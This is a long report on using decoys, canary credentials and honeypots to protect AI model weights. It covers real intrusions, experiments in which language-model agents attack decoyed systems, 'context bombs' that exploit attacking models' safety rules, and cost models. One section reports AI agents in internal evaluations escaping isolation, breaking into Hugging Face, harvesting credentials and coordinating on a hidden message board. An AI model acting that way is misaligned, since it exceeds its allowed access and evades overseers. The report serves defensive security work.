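After a wave of attacks in April 2020, Sophos changed its firewalls to report more about their activity. From these reports, Sophos found a device in Chengdu on which someone had tested parts of the attack two months earlier. Sophos then wrote a hidden program that could collect files and logs from such devices. After consulting its lawyers, Sophos first used the program on 9 July, but saw only somebody writing a simple script.

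On 27 July Sophos installed it on more devices linked to the same group and found an attack it had not known about, which gave full control of a firewall and left few traces. Sophos reproduced the attack and sent customers a fix three days later. It hid the fix among several minor ones because it knew the attackers read its support articles. In August it copied some concealment software from another attacker's device and added protection against it. Sophos found no sign that anyone had yet used that software on a customer.

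Watching the attackers did not protect everyone. By the time Sophos found the new attack, someone had already used it on a law firm and an IT company. After Sophos took over the domains that the attackers' malware contacted for instructions, they switched to malware that waited for instructions, which left no domains to take over. They later tampered with the firewalls' reports to Sophos and took more care on their own test devices. These changes don't show that they had found the hidden program, because they could have been reacting to the fixes and publicity.

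The identity of the group Sophos was watching is less certain. Sophos originally called it Double Helix, after a research institute belonging to a Chinese company, and TechTarget reported the surveillance under that name. In December 2024 Sophos changed the name to "gbigmao", which someone had used to register several of the devices. It still had medium confidence that the institute owned the device in Chengdu.

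Sophos could watch the attackers without exposing anything of its own, but a lab that watches an intruder on its own network may risk having its weights stolen.

### Resecurity's false customer records

Resecurity, another security company, led an intruder into false systems. The company says in *Synthetic Data* that it noticed someone probing its public services on 21 November 2025. It set up a decoy account that opened an imitation business application containing more than 28,000 false customer records and 190,000 false payment records. A chat system with messages from 2023 made the account look more realistic.

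The intruder logged in, went away and came back on 12 December with software to copy everything. By 24 December he had made more than 188,000 requests, roughly ten a minute. He hid behind other people's home internet connections, but these sometimes failed and exposed his real IP addresses. Resecurity added more false data to keep him busy, then blocked many of the connections to leave him with fewer. The company says it identified his servers and linked him to an email account and a US phone number, and that a foreign police force issued a subpoena.

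In early January 2026, a criminal group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed to have hacked Resecurity, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot*. The group insisted that the data were real, but DataBreaches.Net reported no evidence of this in *Threat actors insisted that Resecurity's honeypot was real data*. The group later removed its post. Resecurity also blamed ShinyHunters, a related group, whose spokesperson denied involvement, according to Techzine's *Resecurity lures attackers into honeypot after hack claim*. Most of what is known about the operation comes from Resecurity, which sells security services.

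Some of the "synthetic" data came from earlier breaches and may have included real people's details, which creates an avoidable privacy problem. The intruder also seems to have been a careless criminal. A state team would probably make fewer mistakes with its connections and might not spend 12 days copying records without checking them.

An AI lab should prepare for the same kind of public boast, because customers and regulators may believe a thief who claims to have its unreleased model. The lab could give its lawyers a dated checksum of each decoy checkpoint in advance, and use it to show that the files the thief publishes are decoys.

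### The Macron campaign's false documents

Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign used false material in 2017 mainly to waste hackers' time. Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran its digital operation, told reporters that staff had entered large numbers of usernames and passwords, some of them false, into fraudulent login pages. He also said they had filled fake email accounts with fake documents. He claimed only that this had slowed the hackers down and gave no measurements.

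The hackers still got real emails, and on 5 May, two days before the final vote, someone published a large collection of the campaign's files. The campaign quickly said that real and false documents were mixed together, which gave readers a reason to doubt all of them. But French rules on election coverage took effect within hours, and the authorities warned the media against spreading the files, so it is hard to tell how much the false documents helped. The hackers' identity was disputed. The head of France's cybersecurity agency said in 2017 that his investigators had found no trace of the Russian group that others suspected. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, and the French government blamed Russian military intelligence in 2025.

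Doubt is less useful for protecting weights. A journalist with thousands of emails may not be able to tell which are false, but a thief with enough computing power can run a checkpoint to see whether it works. False checkpoints might make him copy and test more files, but they don't make the real one less valuable once he has it.

### When a lab can afford to watch

Eidson says Engage is based on the premise that a break-in need not mean a loss. For model weights, this holds only if every copy the intruder can finish making is fake, because the theft of even one real copy is a loss.

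Suppose losing the model would cost the lab $500 million, and each day of watching the intruder carries a 0.1% chance of losing it. Over 30 days the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, so the expected loss is about $15 million. If a separate environment cuts the daily chance to 0.001%, the expected loss falls to about $150,000. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but what the lab could learn about one intruder is probably not worth $15 million.

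Watching an intruder is defensible only if the intruder can't reach the real weights. The false environment should have its own physical servers, administrators' accounts and storage, with no credentials that work on the real systems. The lab's testers should try to get from the false environment to the real systems before an intruder does. Changing permissions on the evaluation team's store may be enough for a few hours of investigation, but not for weeks of watching.

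The lab should also cap outgoing traffic. An intruder could copy out a checkpoint compressed to a sixteenth of its size in about 14 hours at 10 megabits per second, or nearly six days at 1 megabit per second. Limiting the total amount of data is safer than limiting the speed. If the connection closes after 1 GB, the intruder has less than 2% of even the compressed checkpoint, however long he waits. These limits have to cover direct downloads from cloud storage as well as the lab's own network.

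Watching also needs its own written gating criteria. OPM acted only after its intruder had reached the administrators' workstations, and it drew up its eviction plan while he was closing in on the files. The example lab could evict its intruder if any of these things happens:

- He obtains an administrator's credential or reaches a machine outside the agreed area.
- Staff find an account, program or connection that they cannot explain.
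- He tries to attack another organisation.
- The monitoring fails for more than ten minutes.
- Seven days pass without a fresh decision to continue.

The person on duty should be able to evict the intruder without asking anyone. MITRE's template includes a list of people to call when one of these limits is crossed, such as the head of security, a lawyer and the supplier of an affected product.

Finally, the lab should already know whom to contact in government. In 2020, Dutch authorities took two days from Sophos's first request for help to approve a warrant for a server that attackers were using against the company's customers. That was quick for a legal process, but far too slow to prevent the theft of a checkpoint. A lab that first had to find the right office would wait even longer.

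### Leaving it to intelligence services

There is a good case for leaving long observation of state intruders to governments. An intelligence service can compare what the lab sees with intercepted messages and other victims' reports, so it may recognise a group the lab doesn't know. It may also have legal powers to act on what it learns. The lab bears the risk of watching, while much of the benefit goes to other potential victims. In an operation of RAND's highest class, a few security staff could also easily misread what the intruders let them see.

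But government involvement doesn't make watching safe. OPM is a government agency and had help from the Department of Homeland Security. Sophos, a private company, found a serious attack 18 days after first using its hidden program, and fixed it in another three. An intelligence service needs help from people who know how the lab names its files to plant a believable checkpoint in the evaluation team's store, and it can't respond in the first few minutes, when the lab's own systems have to cut off the token.

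The example lab should therefore keep control of its decoys, containment and evidence, and leave any long observation to a government agency that asks for it and has the legal authority. The lab should still insist that the observation happen in a separate environment, and keep the right to stop it. Without such a request, the lab should block access to the weights immediately, spend a day or two at most quietly looking for the intruder's other ways in, and then close them all at the same time.

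## How well decoys catch human and AI intruders in experiments

OPM, Sophos and Resecurity all watched real intruders, but nobody knows what those intruders would have done if the defenders had acted differently. An experiment can help answer this by giving some attackers a network with decoys and others the same network without them. Researchers have tried this with professional hackers and, more recently, with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps.

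### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested about 130 professional red-teamers, people who attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), they spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that it might. This made four groups, of about 32 people each if divided evenly.

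Both the decoys and the warning hindered progress towards the real targets. According to the summary in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), red-teamers who had heard the warning made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. One group heard the warning on a network with no decoys, so the researchers could separate the warning's effect from that of the decoys.

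This supports the example lab's plan to say publicly that it uses decoys. Game theory left open whether it should. But two days is a short time, and a state team with months to spare can work slowly and cautiously and may still steal the weights. On the other hand, the study may understate the effect, because a red-teamer who touches a decoy in an exercise has less to lose than a real intruder.

Red-teamers who believed they were facing deception were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt, and to become frustrated. It is unclear whether the belief caused these reactions or resulted from them. The researchers chose who heard the warning but not who believed it, and someone who is making no progress may start to blame decoys.

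### Honeyquest

Building a network for each experiment is slow and expensive. For *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer and Achleitner (2024) used a questionnaire instead. They showed 47 people text of the kind an intruder would see, such as file listings and web server logs, and recorded what the participants thought was worth attacking. The material covered 25 types of decoy and 19 genuine security risks. When decoys were present, participants were about 22% less likely on average to find a genuine risk.

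A reduction of this size would help most companies, but a lab that can lose its model in a single theft would still face most of the danger. For such a lab, the alert from a decoy therefore matters more than distracting the intruder.

The participants fell for decoys 37% of the time and picked out genuine weaknesses 44% of the time, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. At 37%, one decoy would miss most human intruders, but three would catch about 75% (1 − 0.63³) of those who saw all three, if people judged each decoy independently. The simulated thieves at Columbia all touched a decoy, but they had at least ten to find.

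Marking a line of text is much easier than breaking into a system, and it carries no risk. Some experiments do penalise mistakes. In the hacking game in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), players searched a network of 40 systems for files of credit card PINs, knew that some systems might be false, and were penalised for attacking a false one. Many of Kahlhofer and Achleitner's results were consistent with earlier work on real systems, which gives some support to their use of text marking. Kahlhofer and Krieger still call the basic methods for measuring deception underdeveloped in *Beyond Guesswork* (2026).

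### The same test on AI models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). They recommend honeypots designed for AI agents, partly because defenders know almost nothing about how agents behave in real attacks. For now, most of the evidence has to come from laboratory tests.

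In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton gave the Honeyquest test to 21 language models from ten providers. They collected 10,962 decisions on 174 queries, three for each model and query, and compared the models with the 47 people in the original study. The researchers all work for Horizon3.ai, a security vendor, which summarised the study in a white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026).

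| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bait overall | 78.5% | 37% |
| Bait in file listings | 82% | 42% |
| Bait in web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Bait in web responses | 84% | 36% |
| Bait in web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Found genuine weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

When a model wrote in its reasoning that something might be a trap, it still attacked 73% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were not noticeably better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always recognised the traps but still took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick seldom recognised them and took 68%.

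The white paper's chart suggests that newer versions of the same model are harder to fool, although the paper concludes that more capable models are not. Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. GPT-5.4 took it 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. The trend is not encouraging for defenders, but all of these rates are still far above the human one.

Decoys did not distract the models from genuine weaknesses as they had distracted people. The white paper attributes this to an AI attacker's ability to pursue the bait and the real target at the same time. That may well be true of a real attack, but the test could have produced the same result simply because it let a model mark both in one answer. The models also marked bait and genuine weaknesses at almost the same rate, so a general tendency to mark anything interesting would explain both high scores. The scores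 don't show how an agent chooses when it can act on only one target at a time.

In the test, the models read text rather than attacking a live system. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a fixed prompt in one turn, without tools or memory. The test covered only the early stage in which an intruder looks around, not moving between machines or taking data out. For the example lab, it is therefore much better evidence of whether an agent would find the contractor's folder tempting than of whether it would open the manifest before the real checkpoint.

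Cordeiro and colleagues found that AI agents prepared to expect deception recognised nearly all the honeypots they faced, whereas unprepared agents missed most of them. A lab should therefore not assume that a decoy would catch 78.5% of AI intruders, because that figure comes from unprepared models and a capable attacker has good reason to prepare their own.

### AI agents in a live cloud account

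Tracebit has run tests that more closely resemble the theft at the example lab, with agents attacking working accounts on Amazon's cloud. The company sells decoys, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* describes AI attackers as an existential threat to a company like Tracebit.

Tracebit (2026) reported 951 runs with ten models. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs, a canary triggered a warning before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. In the other runs, about 39, the defender had no warning in time.

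Eight minutes is enough time for the example lab's automatic response to work, but not for its engineer to respond. CloudTrail's delay in delivering log files could use up most of that time, unless Tracebit's figure already includes the delay.

Tracebit also repeated the Tularosa study with AI agents. According to hrbrmstr, just telling an agent that decoys might be present sharply reduced its success, especially for Claude Opus 4.7. This seems to conflict with *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which models had to look for traps and still fell for them. Prinos, Brush and Denton suggest the difference could come from the environment, the prompts or the types of decoy. The two studies also measured different things, and a wary agent may give up on real targets without getting better at avoiding decoys.

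A defender can leave a warning where an attacking AI agent will read it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested this and eight other techniques, which the company calls context bombs. The first ones were short texts meant to trigger the attacking model's safety rules. Tracebit planted them inside decoy secrets, so reading one would also raise an alert. Later versions include encrypted material that the agent has to spend time cracking and a recovery service that keeps it waiting.

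Tracebit tested seven models in 773 runs. Each agent began with limited rights and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. The comparison accounts already contained ordinary canaries, so the test measured what the tricks added. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the tricks, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine tricks together. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused the task or its provider blocked it; counting them would have made the defence look better.

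Four of the seven models never reached an objective against the combined tricks in a total of 40 runs. GLM succeeded in two runs out of ten and Opus in three, but OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight. Astra's average run time rose from nine minutes to 81, and its average model bill from $5.55 to $21.77. An extra $16 would not discourage anyone who hopes to steal a frontier model. The 81 minutes include time after Astra reached an objective, so they do not show that the tricks would have delayed a theft by more than an hour.

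The most effective single trick in the published comparison was a fake report by security testers that labelled real targets as canaries. With this trick alone, successful runs by four of the models fell from 39 out of 40 to two. Unlike an ordinary decoy, it makes something real look fake. The example lab could leave a note in the evaluation team's store saying that the genuine checkpoint is bait. But an intruder who realised the note was false would know exactly which files to copy, and a researcher who believed it might stop using those files or report a colleague for opening them.

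Each model had only about ten runs per scenario, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects future models to be trained on its research. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes a smaller experiment with honeytokens and traps designed around weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory. Cordeiro and colleagues report that these defences protected all 11 practice machines on which they were tested, but the attackers in that experiment had no special preparation either.

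### Moving an agent to an isolated copy

In most of these tests, the real target stays within reach while the decoy competes for the attacker's attention. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried to remove the real target as soon as an attacker revealed itself. Cheswick had done something similar by hand when he built a jail for his intruder. Their system does it automatically for web applications:

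1. Before any attack, two AI agents study the application's source code, predict where an intruder will strike, and plan false pages, hints and honeytokens for those places.
2. A program called a router watches every visitor. It treats a visitor as a suspect after a recognisable attack pattern or a burst of requests for pages that do not exist.
3. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a false page or attacks one of the predicted weak points.
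4. From then on, the router sends all new requests from that visitor to a "shadow", a copy of the application with its own network, its own storage and a fake secret.

The router follows fixed rules, so no model has to make decisions during the attack. Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes per application and cost $2.00 to $2.40.

Roh and colleagues tested two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX. ARTEX is a freely available attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Neither attacker had advance information about which flaw an application contained.

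| Attacker | Applications | Broken into without decoys | Broken into with decoys and router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used while designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The first row is the least reliable evidence, because the researchers designed the defence using this attacker and these applications, and the same model also planned the decoys. The last row is a better test, since neither the attacker nor the applications had been used to design the defence. But each application faced only one attack per arrangement. The second and third rows together include 30 valid tests on applications that ARTEX had broken into when they had no decoys. None of these 30 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 11.6% (1 − 0.025^(1/30)) at the usual 95% confidence level.

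Roh and colleagues checked the shadow as well as the real application, which let them see how the defence worked. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended applications, its attack succeeded on the shadow and left the real application intact, so the decoys worked more by diverting attacks than by making them fail. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly identified one decoy but presented another as real.

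A version with extra router rules and a language model that invented more bait during the attack did not do significantly better. This is consistent with the argument against putting a model behind a decoy server, since the inexpensive part of the system produced most of the benefit.

Results from other AI-specific decoys are suggestive, but not directly comparable. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which puts false entry points beside the vulnerable one and leaves both open. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare also leaves the real target reachable, but its reported results include no successful attacks on 15 applications, so a decoy can work in a test without closing off the target.

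The example lab could adapt this idea. Its storage service currently cancels the token when someone opens the false manifest. A gateway in front of the store could instead answer all later requests that use that token from a second store that holds only decoys. The intruder would lose access to the real checkpoint without seeing an error message, and the lab would have more time to look for the intruder's other ways in.

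The switch would still come too late for an intruder who opens the real checkpoint first. In one run, ten requests were already on their way to the real application when the router confirmed the attacker, and they finished there. A download that started before the switch might also finish. Tracking attackers was also easy in the experiment, because each one came through its own dedicated connection. On a real network, the router would treat an intruder who changes address or account as a new visitor, so the lab would have to treat every credential on the researcher's workstation as belonging to the same intruder.

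### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations when they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

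A canary credential could have caught the agents at several stages. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that the agents collected credentials on OpenAI's systems and used them to reach other machines. Cox's *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (2026) lists 11 points in the two intrusions where one of Tracebit's decoys might have raised an alert.

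But neither of these accounts mentions a decoy that did raise an alert, and neither does Forlini's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*. Cox would have had good reason to mention one, since his company sells decoys. The incident shows that AI agents will collect and use credentials in a real intrusion, which is what a canary credential relies on. It does not show how many decoys they would have touched, or how soon.

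At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's speakers recommended honeytokens and other deception to slow down AI attackers. They argued that an agent which finds a credential would have to consider whether using it might set off an alarm. Tracebit's experiments give this some support, since most of its agents slowed down or gave up. The models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* often recognised a trap and took it anyway, which would not slow them but would alert the defender. A well-prepared attacker would try to build an agent that can reliably tell decoys from real credentials, so that decoys would neither slow it down nor alert the defender.

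Decoys would also have addressed a problem that Hugging Face described after the attack. Its staff had to piece together thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new approaches. Its automated security system raised an alert but rated it too low and did not call the engineer on duty. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI apparently learned of the outside break-in only when Hugging Face disclosed it. An alert from a canary credential would have been easier to interpret, but it would have made no difference if the same system had also rated it as minor.

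The agents also shared what they found on an improvised message board. If one had posted a canary credential there, others might have tried it and set off a series of alerts, but an agent that recognised the credential as a decoy could have warned the rest. This risk is another reason for the lab to use several kinds of canary.

An AI developer that runs such evaluations can plant canary credentials on its test machines to detect when an agent has left its assigned task. Because a cybersecurity evaluation may ask the agent to steal credentials, the developer would have to put the canaries outside the systems that the task allows the agent to attack. It would also have to tell the people running the evaluation what an alert means, or they may mistake it for part of the test.

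## How much of an AI developer's security budget deception deserves

Decoys compete for money with measures that keep intruders away from the weights altogether, and AI developers still have a lot of security work to do. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

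### The case for spending on decoys

Decoys can catch an intruder who has got past other defences. The example lab's login check accepts the stolen token, but the lab gets an alert if the intruder also tries a canary credential. This works however the intruder broke in, which Zscaler, a seller of deception software, considers especially useful against AI attackers that can find and exploit new flaws. Zscaler also quotes 2026 advice from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to plant canaries and authorise containment in advance.

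Decoys can also be very cheap. In one MITRE example, a company fills a few shared folders with false test results and puts them where a snooping employee would look, such as the chief executive's private file-sharing site. Decoys set off few alerts, so an existing security team can investigate every alert. The example lab expects about two false alarms a year from six decoy checkpoints.

A decoy prevents the theft of model weights only if the intruder falls for it before copying a real checkpoint and the lab responds before the copying finishes. When MITRE launched Engage, Maretta Morovitz said that in ordinary defence the attacker has to be right only once, but that with deception "the adversary only needs to be wrong once." This overstates the value of decoys because it leaves out both conditions.

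### The case against

A decoy cannot prevent theft by itself. At the example lab, the false manifest raises the alert, but the lab has to cancel the token to stop the thief. The lab could have stopped him earlier by not giving the researcher's account access to a full checkpoint. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to all its weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that makes copying difficult. If the evaluation team tested the model through such an interface, its store would not need to hold a checkpoint.

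A cap on outgoing traffic works even if nobody notices the intruder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every system that handles the most sensitive weights inside a "Weight Enclave" whose hardware limits outgoing data. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted physical media. The cap could make training across several sites impractical, and it works only if the model is much larger than the data the enclave needs to send out. The draft does not set an exact limit.

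Decoys also need people to run them. MITRE's *Engage for Decision Makers* (2022) warns that deception tools are not "fire and forget". MITRE also admits that it struggles to train new teams for engagement operations, and thinks most operations will fail without competent operators. MITRE's *What is AE* (2022) describes deception as an addition to ordinary security operations, not a replacement for them.

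### Where security standards place deception

RAND's benchmark for securing weights includes honeypots from SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate scale for protecting research ideas, which includes canary traps from level 4. They say a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas. Such a developer would have honeypots but not necessarily canary traps.

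Neither scale ranks measures by value for money. The fourth level for ideas includes canary traps, which involve changing a few numbers in a document, but also shielded buildings and government-style vetting, which are far more expensive. A lab can therefore adopt canary traps without the rest of that level.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 has three relevant controls. SC-26 covers decoys, SC-30 covers concealment and misdirection, and SI-20 covers "tainting", which means planting data or code that can reveal whether someone has taken information out. NIST includes none of them in its low, moderate or high baselines, the default sets of controls for systems of increasing importance, so an organisation adds them only if it decides it needs them.

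Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard as a set of additions to the NIST catalogue, and version 0.1 includes none of the three controls. Their omission is weak evidence against decoys, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and a lab can plant a canary credential in a day. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it states that being named as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

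Anthropic's earlier mention of traps for attackers is still the clearest reference to deception in developers' own security documents, but it doesn't show how much the company was willing to spend on such traps.

### The claim that deception halves the cost of a breach

When MITRE launched Engage in March 2022, it claimed that engagement and deception "can cut the cost of a data breach in half". It gave no source for the figure, which does not appear in its guide for decision makers or in Eidson's article about the launch.

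The figure probably comes from a 2020 report by Kevin Fiscus of Deceptive Defense, produced with Attivo Networks, which sold deception software. According to Security Today's *Cyber Deception Reduces Data Breach Costs by Over 51%* (2020), the report found that companies using deception cut their breach costs by more than 51%, an average of $1.98 million per incident. B2B Cyber Security, a trade site, reported that deception "halves" the cost. The connection to MITRE is inferred from the similar figures and the dates.

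The 51% was a forecast, not a comparison between companies with and without decoys. According to a webinar notice on BrightTALK, Fiscus took industry data on breach costs and "overlayed the benefits of cyber deception". The saving therefore depends on the benefits he assumed. A saving of $1.98 million at 51% implies an average breach cost of about $3.9 million, close to the $3.86 million that IBM reported for 2020.

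Other evidence from the industry is not much stronger. Attivo Networks' *New Cyber Research Records a 91% Reduction in Dwell Time* promotes a 2019 survey of 208 people that Attivo and other vendors sponsored. Dwell time is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. Companies that buy deception software may also have better security teams, which could explain part of the reduction. Attivo's marketing chief told FF News that measuring the return on security controls "can be extremely challenging".

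The forecast would not apply to stolen weights even if it were accurate for ordinary breaches. Fiscus's savings come from faster detection, better response and simpler handling of incidents. A company losing customer records may save money by discovering the theft after a week instead of six months. The example lab would gain much less from the same improvement, because a thief can have the whole checkpoint after 13 minutes. The lab should leave MITRE's figure out of its budget and make its own estimate.

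### Three packages for the example lab

The costs below are assumptions, and a real lab should replace them with its own. A security engineer costs $2,000 a day and works 200 days a year, and the lab spends $20 million a year on security. The average annual cost spreads the cost of setup over three years.

| Package | Setup | Upkeep each year | Average annual cost | Share of security budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
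| Tokens only | 15 days | 20 days | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| Tokens and six decoy checkpoints | 75 days | 75 days | $200,000 | 1% |
| Staffed engagement programme, including all the decoys | 375 days | 1,275 days | $3 million | 15% |

In the first package, the lab plants about 30 canary credentials and sets their alerts to cancel real tokens automatically. Most of the upkeep is renewing the credentials, testing them every month and investigating false alarms. Fees are minor, since even 30 decoy secrets at $0.40 each a month would cost $144 a year.

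The second package adds one decoy checkpoint in each store. For each decoy, someone has to write a story that suits the store, build the folder, have a lawyer review it and let the lab's testers try to spot it. Storage is again a minor expense: six decoys of 1 TB cost $1,800 a year at an assumed $25 per terabyte per month.

The third package costs much more because people have to watch the intruder. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. An engineer who works 200 eight-hour days covers 1,600 of those hours, so the lab needs six people to fill one post. The $3 million also includes $200,000 a year for separate servers. The lab could run a smaller programme with two people, but it would have to stop watching at night or rely on automatic limits.

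### The break-even calculation

A package pays for itself if

a × p × L > C

where a is the added chance of timely detection, p is the chance of an intrusion aimed at the weights in a given year, L is the loss avoided by stopping the theft, and C is the annual cost of the package. "Added" excludes thefts that the lab would have stopped anyway, and "timely" excludes alerts that come too late to save the weights.

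The table shows the smallest value of a at which each package breaks even. The middle case assumes a 5% chance of intrusion and the $500 million loss used earlier for the example lab.

| Package | Low case: p = 0.5%, L = $50 million | Middle case: p = 5%, L = $500 million | High case: p = 10%, L = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 20% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Tokens and decoy checkpoints | 80% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
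| Staffed programme | Impossible | 12% | 0.6% |

The chance of intrusion and the size of the loss matter most, because their product, p × L, is 2,000 times larger in the high case than in the low one. Misjudging the lab's staff costs by a factor of two or three would rarely change the decision on the first two packages.

The loss is also very hard to estimate. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Training costs are only a rough guide, because a lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy but loses its advantage over whoever has the other one. RAND also notes that a stolen model might threaten public safety or national security. A lab that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

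The added chance of detection can make a package worthless even when the other figures are favourable. Suppose that 30% of intruders touch a decoy before a real checkpoint, that the automatic response stops 90% of those, and that the lab's other defences would have missed 60% of them. Then

a = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 16%

In the middle case, the second package would save an expected $4 million a year at a cost of $200,000. The 30% rate is an assumption. Experiments have found both lower and higher rates, depending on the attacker and the number of decoys, but none has measured the rate for thieves looking for weights. The rate might be close to zero for a dishonest researcher who can already read the real checkpoint.

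The 90% depends on the lab's engineering. If the lab waits for the on-call engineer to act on the alert, the value of a falls to almost nothing on the faster line, and the lab loses most of the $200,000 however many intruders touch its decoys. So automating the response is probably a better use of the next $50,000 than buying more decoys.

### What to buy first

Even if the second package breaks even, another measure might do more with the same money, so the next table compares it with the two main alternatives in the middle case. The costs and effects of the alternatives are assumptions too. The figure for the traffic cap includes the cost of slower research.

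| Measure | Annual cost | Share of thefts stopped | Expected saving a year | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interface instead of the evaluation team's copy | $300,000 | 40% | $10 million | $33 |
| Tokens and decoy checkpoints | $200,000 | 16% | $4 million | $20 |
| A hardware cap on outgoing traffic | $3 million | 60% | $15 million | $5 |

On these figures, access limits save more per dollar than decoys, as the critics claim, but the traffic cap saves less. The cap still saves the most money overall, so it would be a mistake to rank measures only by saving per dollar. A lab that chose decoys over the cap on that basis would have many more models stolen.

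The lab can afford all three measures, but their savings overlap. If the interface and the cap work independently, together they let through 24% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed (0.6 × 0.4). The decoys' added chance of detection then falls from 16% to about 4%, and their expected saving falls from $4 million a year to roughly $970,000, which is still nearly five times their cost.

The cap also makes decoys more useful against the intruders who remain. If copying the full checkpoint takes days, even the engineer on call can respond to a decoy's alert before the copying finishes.

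The staffed programme is much harder to justify. It costs $2.8 million a year more than the second package, so in the middle case it would have to stop an additional 11.2% of attempted thefts to pay for itself. Only about 10.5% of attempts would still succeed with the interface, the cap and the decoys in place, so the programme would not recover its extra cost even if it stopped all of them.

A lab that stood to lose $5 billion, with the same 5% chance of intrusion, would need the programme to stop only about 1.1% more attempts. But the programme would still have to stop thefts that the decoys alone would miss, and most of its staff would be watching intruders the lab had already detected.

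The example lab could reasonably spend about 1% of its security budget on deception. It should plant the tokens straight away, because they take only 15 days to set up and don't depend on other projects. The decoy checkpoints can follow once the lab has removed unnecessary copies of the real ones, which also leaves fewer stores that need a decoy. If a government agency wants the lab to watch an intruder for weeks, the agency should pay for the staff.
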